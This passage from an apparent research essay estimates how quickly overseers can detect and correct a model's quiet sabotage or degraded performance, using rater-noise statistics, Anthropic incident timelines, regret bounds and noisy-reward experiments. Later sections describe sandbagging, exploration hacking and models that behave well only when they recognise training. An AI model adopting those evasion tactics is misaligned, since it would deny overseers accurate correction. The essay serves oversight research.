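The figures so far assume that raters label each episode on the day the model completes it. If labels arrive d days late, detection also comes d days later, and a drop of size δ produces δ × R × d more excess failures. A two-week delay adds 280 excess failures to the 590 for a 2-point drop, and 840 to the 200 for a 6-point drop. The totals are then about 1,040 for 6 points, 870 for 2 points and 1,310 for 1 point, so the 6-point drop no longer does the least harm.

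Waiting for a better label can still be worthwhile. A bug fix that looks sound to a rater may fail in a customer's hands a few weeks later, and labels based on such outcomes might be almost free of error. With perfect labels, the overseer needs only 1,470 episodes, or just over seven days of work instead of 29 days. The overseer would therefore detect the 2-point drop sooner by waiting for outcomes if they arrive within about 22 days. If raters miss most sabotaged episodes, even a delay of many months could be worthwhile, as long as the sabotage eventually shows in the outcomes.

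Delayed outcomes can remove the advantage of sequential testing in clinical trials, because doctors keep recruiting patients while they wait for results. *Evaluating the Impact of Outcome Delay* cites earlier findings that the whole gain in efficiency may disappear if the delay is more than half the recruitment period. A deployed model, however, keeps working whichever test the overseer uses, so the delay adds the same time to both. With a two-week delay, Wald's test would detect the 2-point drop after about 32 days on average and the fixed-sample test after 43, which preserves the 11-day advantage.

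Signals that need no labels could in principle give an earlier warning. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested this on models whose accuracy fell during long conversations. Automatic measures of coherence and stability did not fall with accuracy. The failing models' replies became more alike and stayed locally coherent, so a monitor looking for a decline in quality would have missed the problem. The initial loss of accuracy also came within the first 20 turns, before a detector could establish what was normal.

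Other signals can show that something has changed, but not whether the change is for the worse. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) repeatedly checked the probabilities that commercially hosted models assigned to their next words. It found 37 suspected unannounced changes across seven providers, at an estimated cost of $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives. An overseer could use such a check to decide when to start labelling more, but it would not help with a model degraded from the first day.

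### Two cases at Anthropic

Anthropic's faults and product changes in 2025 and 2026 show how long detection can take in practice. None was sabotage, though one of the changes, a lower default reasoning effort, was a deliberate trade-off.

| Fault or change | Introduced | Fixed or reversed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Stray characters in answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
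| Compiler bug | 25 August 2025 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | 10 to 18 |
| Lower default reasoning effort in Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Claude Code discarding earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

The first fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If the model normally failed 10% of requests and every misrouted request failed, the overall failure rate would have risen by 0.72 percentage points, because a tenth of the misrouted requests would have failed anyway. Detecting that rise would take about 11,000 perfect labels, or about 45,000 from the running example's raters. If only half of the misrouted requests failed, detection would take about 55,000 perfect labels. The company in the running example would have collected 4,800 labels in the 24 days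 before a change in how traffic was distributed made the fault worse.

When the fault peaked at 16% of requests, about 35 perfectly accurate labels would have been enough to detect it if every affected request had failed. The speed of detection therefore depended greatly on the share of requests affected.

Anthropic had far more traffic than the company in the running example, so it had enough episodes, but it lacked reliable verdicts on them. It said its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, which looked like random variation. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the company did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change.

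The overall average also hid that the routing fault affected some users much more than others. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users who made requests in this period had at least one message misrouted. Comparing whole conversations or users might have exposed the fault sooner than averaging over all requests. Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on its production systems.

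Anthropic's own tests detected the effect of the first change in 2026, a lower reasoning effort that made Claude Code slightly less capable. The company accepted this in exchange for speed, then reversed the decision after users objected. The second was a bug that affected only sessions left idle for over an hour. It passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

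The 3% drop caused by the instruction to keep answers short appeared only when engineers ran a broader set of evaluations. If that means 3 percentage points from a 10% failure rate, a reliable comparison would take about 1,400 independent tasks with the instruction and as many without it. An evaluation chosen from many because it showed a drop may exaggerate the effect, but the same drop appeared in Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

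Such a controlled comparison can be much faster than monitoring, because engineers can run thousands of tasks at once instead of waiting for labels on live work. In deployment, the overseer in the running example would have needed about 2,640 labels, or 13 days, to detect a 3-point drop. Anthropic reversed the change after four days, but its engineers were already investigating complaints that had begun with the earlier changes in March.

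InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 Claude Code session files, which found that the model had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing first. Changes in how a model approaches tasks may show up sooner than a rise in failures, though they do not prove that the results are worse. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account did not verify every claim in the audit, but that the symptoms it described closely matched the causes the company had found.

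Anthropic now plans to use a more gradual release, with a waiting period and broader tests, for changes that might reduce capability. The waiting period's usefulness depends on its length. If the company in the running example gave half of its episodes to the new version and split its 200 daily labels equally between the two versions, it would need about 54 days to detect a 3-point drop with its usual raters, or 14 days with perfect labels.

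## How quickly retraining corrects the behaviour

With ordinary raters, the fixed-sample test takes 29 days to detect the 2-point drop, and about 590 excess failures occur in that time. Much of the delay comes from guarding against false alarms. A company doesn't need such strong evidence to retrain. When choosing between two versions of a model, it can keep the one that looks better, and on average it will gain even when the difference could easily be due to chance.

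### Choosing between two versions

Suppose the company has both the honest and the degraded version but doesn't know which is which. In machine learning, a rule for what to do in each situation is called a policy, so each version is a policy. Raters label n episodes from each version, and the company keeps the version with fewer flags. The chance that it keeps the honest one is

P = Φ( Jδ / √( [ q₀(1 − q₀) + q₁(1 − q₁) ] / n ) )

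where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z, and q₀ and q₁ are the flagged shares of 16.0% and 17.2%.

| Labels on each version | Chance of keeping the honest version | Chance of a significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 18% |
| 3,000 | 89% | 35% |
| 11,890 | 99% | 80% |

With 1,000 labels on each version, the company would keep the wrong one about 24% of the time and so average about 5 excess failures a day afterwards. If it had started with the degraded version and required a statistically significant result before switching, the average would be about 16.

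This rule suits a company with no reason to prefer either version. If the honest version were already in use and the degraded one were a proposed update, the company would install the update 24% of the time by counting flags, but only about 1% of the time if it required a significant result.

The same principle applies to training, where each label makes behaviour that passed slightly more likely or behaviour that was flagged slightly less likely. A single update is barely more likely to help than to harm, but over many updates the random errors partly cancel and the average improvement adds up.

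### How random rater errors slow training

In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. If a pass earns 1 and a flag earns 0, a good episode in the running example earns 0.9 on average and a failed one earns 0.3. The difference, 0.6, is J. With perfect labels the difference would be 1, so random rater errors reduce the average training signal to J times its full size.

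Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does to GRPO, a common training method that compares several attempts at the same task and divides by the spread of their rewards. If p is the probability of a bad solution, their equation for its average change over time is

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

where η is the step size and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. When J is positive, bad solutions become rarer and eventually disappear, and noise only affects how long this takes. When J is zero there is no systematic change, and when it is negative bad solutions take over. Rad and colleagues trained a small model on Python tasks with artificial errors, and its accuracy began to fall instead of rise at about J = 0, as the equation predicts.

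At a failure rate of about 11%, J/σ for the running example's raters is half what it would be for perfect raters. With the same step size, the model therefore needs about twice as many labels to make the same average progress. The random part of the updates also builds up over those extra labels. To keep it at its original level, the developer has to halve the step size, and training then takes four times as many labels as it would with perfect raters. Detection requires the same increase, and in both cases most of it comes from the factor of 1/J².

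*Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2026) derives the same rule for training on preferences, where each label records which of two responses is better. Randomly flipping labels multiplies the error in what the model learns by 1/J, so reaching the same accuracy takes about 1/J² times as many labels. The paper also shows that no method can avoid this factor in the underlying estimation problem.

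False alarms slow retraining more as the model improves. According to Rad and colleagues, a low failure rate eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is the training time, if raters never flag good work, but only in proportion to 1/t if they sometimes do. With false alarms, halving the failure rate therefore takes twice the total training time, instead of about 1.4 times. Their equation assumes that error rates depend only on whether the work is good or bad, which isn't true when raters share errors.

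### Christiano's bound on the total loss

Regret is the total value lost compared with a chosen better policy over the same period. Christiano's goal for the low-stakes setting is that regret compared with an aligned model should be no more than

O(ρk√T)

where the O means that the formula leaves out a constant factor. T is the number of decisions. The second quantity, ρ, is the most value that a single decision can gain or lose if the system makes every later decision well. The latency, k, is the number of decisions between an episode and the update that uses its label. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision, ρk/√T, shrinks towards zero.

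His argument first splits the total loss, or regret, into losses from single decisions. It starts with a history in which the system makes every decision well, then replaces those decisions one at a time with the ones the actual system made. Each replacement adds at most ρ to the regret, and these additions sum to the total. Training can therefore work on one decision at a time, as long as its objective measures the value of that decision correctly.

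The √T comes from online convex optimisation, the mathematics of making repeated choices while learning from their results. A convex loss is bowl-shaped, so small downhill steps lead towards the lowest point. For such losses, gradient descent satisfies

regret ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2

where D is the distance from the starting policy to the target, G is the steepest slope and η is again the step size. The first term is the cost of approaching the target slowly, and the second is the cost of overreacting to individual labels. The best compromise is a step size of D/(G√T), which makes the total DG√T. Christiano works through the case where k is 1 and expects longer delays to behave in much the same way.

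The bound gives no useful figure for the running example. Suppose each failed fix counts as a loss of 1 and the company retrains every night, so that k is about 1,000. Ignoring constants, the bound for a year is 1,000 × √365,000, or about 604,000 failures, which is more than the year's 365,000 episodes. The bound would fall to an average of 2 points per episode only after 2.5 billion episodes.

A tighter bound is possible for convex losses. The company could rotate its episodes among k separate learners, so that each learner would get the label for its previous episode before receiving its next one. Each learner would make T/k decisions, so the total regret would be k√(T/k), or √(kT). Over a year that is about 19,100 failures, still more than the 7,300 that an uncorrected 2-point drop would cause.

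The argument also depends on several assumptions, some of which Christiano discusses. He first supposes that training can compute the value of each decision exactly, then accepts that it can't, because some consequences take years to appear. He settles for doing as well as an aligned model in expectation, given what people know at the time. Random rater errors are compatible with this goal, but if raters consistently pass bad work, training has the wrong objective.

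The loss of a neural network is not convex either, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. Christiano replies that whatever prevents training from finding the best network also limits the aligned model it could have produced. On this view, the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. This is plausible but unproven, and it requires an aligned policy to be about as easy to find as a misaligned one. A company that had saved an honest version of the model would know that such a policy exists, but it may have no such evidence if the model has been degraded from the first day.

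Finally, Christiano assumes that the system sometimes acts at random, which provides data about the alternatives to its usual decisions. A model that avoids trying better behaviour would violate this assumption.

### Fixed gaps, worst gaps and separate types of task

Regret can grow much more slowly than √T if one policy is clearly better. The simplest model of this is the multi-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards. If one option is worse by δ, the learner needs roughly 1/δ² trials to detect the difference. Each trial of the worse option adds δ to the regret, so these trials add roughly 1/δ. Regret also keeps growing with log T, because the learner has to keep rechecking the option that looks worse. In the running example, each doubling of the period would eventually add about 130 excess failures, even for the best possible learner.

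A learner that doesn't know the gap in advance needs a guarantee that holds for every possible gap. Over a period of length T, the worst gap is about 1/√T, which is small enough to go undetected for most of the period but large enough to add up to a loss of about √T. Doubling the period therefore increases the loss by about 41%. The ceiling on undetected harm grew with the square root of time for the same reason.

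Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proves an even better result for cases where the best response to each prompt beats every alternative by at least some fixed margin and the learner's family of reward models includes the true one. The total expected loss from using the top-ranked response then stays below a constant, however long the process runs, because the chance of ranking the wrong response first falls exponentially as labels accumulate. When choosing between two versions, the chance of keeping the wrong one falls from 11% with 3,000 labels on each to 1% with 10,000 and 0.004% with 30,000.

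Kang's measure counts only the top-ranked response towards the loss. It leaves out the worse responses that the model keeps producing so that people can compare them with better ones. The company in the running example would have to count every failed fix that reached a customer.

Learning also takes longer if the model has to learn each type of task separately. Suppose there are 100 equally common types and nothing the model learns about one helps with another. Getting 3,000 labels on each version for every type would take more than eight years, compared with 30 days when one comparison covers all the work. With S separate types, the worst-gap bound on regret grows by a factor of √S, or 10 here, because each type has T/S decisions and S√(T/S) = √(ST).

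A drop concentrated in one type is easier to correct. If the failure rate on one type rises from 10% to 30%, 100 labels on each version for that type will identify the better one about 98% of the time. Collecting those 200 labels at two a day would still take 100 days, unless the company labelled more of that type.

Neural networks usually apply some of what they learn on one task to others, so real retraining should fall between these extremes. But this transfer isn't guaranteed, as the model called Oak showed in the sandbagging game.

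### Errors that retraining cannot average out

Christiano's bound assumes that a perfect training signal is available. Buhl and colleagues replace it with debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and training rewards the one that wins over a judge. The judge is a model that simulates human judgement. They allow for a system that plays this game well and still gives wrong answers in a share ε' of cases, and they suggest a regret bound of

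O(ρk√T + ρε'T)

The first term is Christiano's and covers the learning period. The second is the loss from errors that remain after learning, and it grows by the same amount with every decision. The table compares the two terms for k = 100 and ε' = 1%, ignoring constants and measuring losses in units of ρ.

| Decisions | Cost of learning (k√T) | Cost of remaining errors (ε'T) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
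| 1 million | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| 10 billion | 10 million | 100 million |

The second term overtakes the first at 100 million decisions. At 1,000 episodes a day this would take 274 years, but a system that made 10 million decisions a day would reach that number in ten days. The crossing point depends on how loose the first term is. With the tighter √(kT), the crossing would occur at one million decisions.

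Buhl and colleagues assume that each remaining error does as much damage as a single decision can. They think it plausible that people make fewer errors when the errors would be more serious, which would reduce the total damage. But the experts who rated mental health responses disagreed most on the highest-stakes items, so an overseer would have to check whether its own raters make fewer errors when the stakes are higher.

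Weng and colleagues also separate random from systematic errors. In their setting, a share α of the labels comes from an arbitrary bad source, and the rest may be flipped at random. The error in what the model learns is then of the order of 1/(J√n) + α, where n is the number of labels. More labels reduce only the first term. With J = 0.6 and α = 1%, the two terms are equal at about 28,000 labels, and adding more labels beyond that could reduce the total by at most half.

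Training may also encourage errors that raters share. If raters flag only 20% of sabotaged fixes, a good fix earns an average reward of 0.9 and a sabotaged one 0.8. Training still favours the good fix, but only a sixth as strongly as when raters flag 70%. With 3,000 labels on each version, the company would keep the honest version 58% of the time. If raters flagged only 5% of sabotaged fixes, a lower rate than for good ones, training would favour sabotage.

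A small positive signal can still be misleading, because hidden failures, which raters usually miss, also earn more reward than ordinary ones (0.8 on average, compared with 0.3). Suppose a model starts with 10 ordinary failures and 2 hidden ones in every 100 episodes, and training turns 5 of the ordinary failures into hidden ones. The flagged share would fall from 16.2% to 13.7%, below an honest model's 16.0%, but the model would still fail in 12% of episodes.

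### Experiments with noisy rewards

Experiments with artificial random errors mostly support the theory. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye trained models to write short Python programs and rewarded them for passing unit tests. They reversed every test result in a randomly chosen fraction f of the groups of attempts. Each reversed group pushes the model in the opposite direction, so the average signal shrinks to 1 − 2f of its original size.

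Reversing 20% of groups therefore gives a J of 0.6, as in the running example. Qwen3 8B, an openly available model, scored within 1 percentage point of the 89.0% it reached with correct rewards. Its score was 2 points lower with 30% reversed and fell substantially with 40%. The 95% interval at 20% ran from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better, so the experiment can't rule out a lasting loss as large as the drop in the running example. The intervals also cover only differences between training runs tested on the same 90 problems.

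Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute earlier claims that models can learn well even from entirely wrong answers. They checked the data behind one such claim and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. After they removed these, a model trained on the remaining wrong answers scored 8% to 10% lower on mathematics tests than one trained on correct answers, and about the same as one rewarded only for formatting its answers properly.

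Real human mistakes had a similar effect. Of 600 examples of questions translated into database queries, 372 contained errors. Across five models, accuracy was 5% to 12% lower after training on the original examples than after training on corrected ones.

These findings are easier to reconcile with those of Plesner and colleagues if the kind of error matters as well as its frequency. Plesner and colleagues redrew their errors each time a task came up, so a wrong solution that earned a reward once would usually lose it later. With an incorrect answer key, the same wrong answer earns a reward every time. The error rates also differed greatly. Zhu and Kang measured a loss of 1.5% when only 10% of the answers were wrong.

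Egashira, Vero and colleagues isolated this difference in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026). They trained two models on arithmetic problems and built specific faults into the checker. Random errors delayed learning but barely changed the final result. A checker that consistently rejected correct answers in a certain format had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid that format. Consistently accepting wrong answers was much more harmful.

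When the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to correct, the models learned to give them. By about the 50th training step, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, which left the models almost nothing to learn from, and progress stopped. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", the models added the word to mostly correct reasoning and levelled off below their full ability. When the word was "python", they learned to write code and make up its output, and their accuracy collapsed.

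The checker's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. One version of the checker accepted close answers only on one particular side of the correct answer, so it accepted fewer wrong answers at first than the two-sided version. But it did more damage, especially in one of the models. A J measured before training could be a poor guide to the outcome for the same reason.

A few accurate rewards could repair some of the harm. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker on one training step in ten, models that would have levelled off mostly recovered. The model that would have collapsed needed the checker on every second step. If the one-in-ten result carried over to bug fixes, the company might gain a lot by having specialists label a tenth of its training episodes. But Egashira and colleagues used artificial faults chosen to make the effects easy to study, and real raters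 have many weaknesses at once.

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested real faults and found much less harm. Zhang trained small coding models on 250 tasks. One set of training runs used the original tests, about three per task, which accept some wrong programs every time. The other used about 105 automatically generated tests per task. After 400 steps, the models trained with the stricter tests did only 0.20 percentage points better on new tasks, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points on the difference.

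Unlike most of these experiments, this one was precise enough to rule out a 2-point loss, at least for this model and length of training. Some wrong programs did earn rewards under the weaker tests. Of the programs that passed those tests but failed the stricter ones, about 48% were actually wrong (95% interval 36% to 61%). The share of wrong programs that earned rewards did not grow during training, and the same wrong outputs already appeared before training.

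The difference may arise because Egashira and colleagues gave the models one trick that worked on every problem, whereas the gaps in real tests varied from task to task. Larger models, or models trained for longer, might still find a general trick. Zhang also located many of the gaps before training by running only 16 programs per task from the untrained model through both sets of tests. The results predicted well where training would later reward wrong work. A company could similarly have specialists recheck some passed episodes of each type before it trains on the raters' labels.

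### When the model never tries the better behaviour

Training can only reinforce behaviour that occurs. In Rad and colleagues' equation, a model that never produces a good solution does not improve, however accurate the rewards. Methods such as GRPO learn from differences in reward between attempts at the same task. If every attempt in a group fails and the raters are accurate, there is no difference to learn from. With eight attempts per group, about 8% of groups will contain a good solution if the model produces one 1% of the time, and fewer than 1% will if it produces one 0.1% of the time.

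How much this matters for quiet sabotage depends on how the model chooses what to sabotage. If it sabotages a random 2% of episodes, it will usually do the same task properly on another attempt, and training can reward the better attempt. If it always sabotages fixes to logging code, every attempt at such a fix may be bad. Training would then have no good attempts at those fixes to reward, even though the model would look flexible on most tasks.

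A model could also avoid good behaviour during training to stop training from reinforcing it, which researchers call exploration hacking. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to underperform selectively. These models resisted reinforcement learning meant to bring out their full ability, while still doing well on related tasks. Current frontier models also sometimes reasoned explicitly about holding back when they had enough information about their training. However, reasoning about holding back is weaker evidence than doing it, and the models that resisted had been deliberately prepared to do so.

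Buhl and colleagues call the lack of a guarantee against exploration hacking a major gap in their safety case. One of their ideas is to estimate what the untrusted model should be able to discover with more training by taking the best of many samples from a trusted model. If the untrusted model's performance stays below that estimate, it may be avoiding good strategies. They don't yet know how to make any such method reliable. They also warn that more exploration does not necessarily help when the reward is wrong, since the model may find better ways to exploit it.

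Another approach is to train the model on examples of better work before rewarding it. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* combined this fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, using supervisors weaker than the model. The combination reliably restored the performance of models trained to sandbag on mathematics, science and coding problems. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* reports that the sandbagging model was built from gpt-oss-120b and gave plausible but wrong answers in up to 90% of cases when told to. It also reports that the supervisors were the much weaker GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1-8B.

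Such heavy underperformance gives training a strong signal. If an honest model failed 10% of episodes and a sandbagging one failed 90%, ten labels on each model from the raters in the running example would be enough to identify the better one about 99% of the time. For the 2-point drop, the company would need nearly 12,000 labels on each to be as certain. The result shows that weak supervision can correct deliberate underperformance, but it is little evidence of how quickly it would correct a small drop.

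The method also fails if the model can tell when it is in training. MATS, a research programme involved in the study, notes that such a model can perform well during training and keep sandbagging afterwards. The company in the running example has some protection against this if it labels a random sample of real work and the model can't tell which episodes raters will check. A separate set of training tasks would be easier for a model to recognise.

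### Confirming the correction

The company can retrain without a statistically significant result, but it needs stronger evidence before claiming that the problem is gone. The labels it used for training cannot provide that evidence, because training has already fitted the model to them, including their errors. Labels used to choose between versions are unsuitable for the same reason.

Suppose the company trains ten new versions, all of which still fail 12% of episodes, and labels 1,000 episodes from each. After correction for known rater error rates, the version with the fewest flags would still appear, on average, to fail about 9% of episodes. The apparent improvement would come entirely from choosing the lowest of ten noisy estimates. Labelling a fresh sample of that version's episodes and using only those to estimate its failure rate would remove this bias.

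The size of that sample depends on what the company wants to show. The table assumes ordinary raters with known error rates, and failure rates of 12% before retraining and 10% for an honest model. As before, the tests are one-sided at the 5% significance level, with 80% power.

| Failure rate after retraining | Labels needed to show an improvement | Labels needed to detect the remaining drop |
|---|---|---|
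| 11% | 24,200 | 23,300 |
| 10.5% | 10,700 | 92,800 |
| 10.25% | 7,900 | 370,000 |
| 10% | 6,000 | – |

More successful retraining makes it easier to show that the retraining helped but harder to detect any remaining drop. At a failure rate of 10.25%, the company would need about five years of labels to detect it, although the drop would cause only 2.5 excess failures a day. No sample can show that the drop is exactly zero, so the company has to decide how large a drop it can accept.

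Continual retraining complicates the test, because even 6,000 labels take 30 days to collect and the model would change many times in that period. The company could stop updating the model until the test finished, but training would not correct any remaining drop in the meantime. It could instead save a copy of the model and give that copy a random share of the daily work while it kept training the main model. The result would strictly apply only to the saved copy, and later updates could bring the problem back.

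Fresh labels from the same raters would also repeat their systematic mistakes. In Zhang's experiment, rewards during training were 8.4 points higher with the weaker tests than with the stricter ones, with no corresponding gain on new tasks. Waiting to see which fixes failed for customers would be a more reliable check. If those outcomes were free of error, about 1,550 fresh episodes would be enough to confirm a fall from 12% to 10%, and the measured change would include any change in faults that the raters miss.
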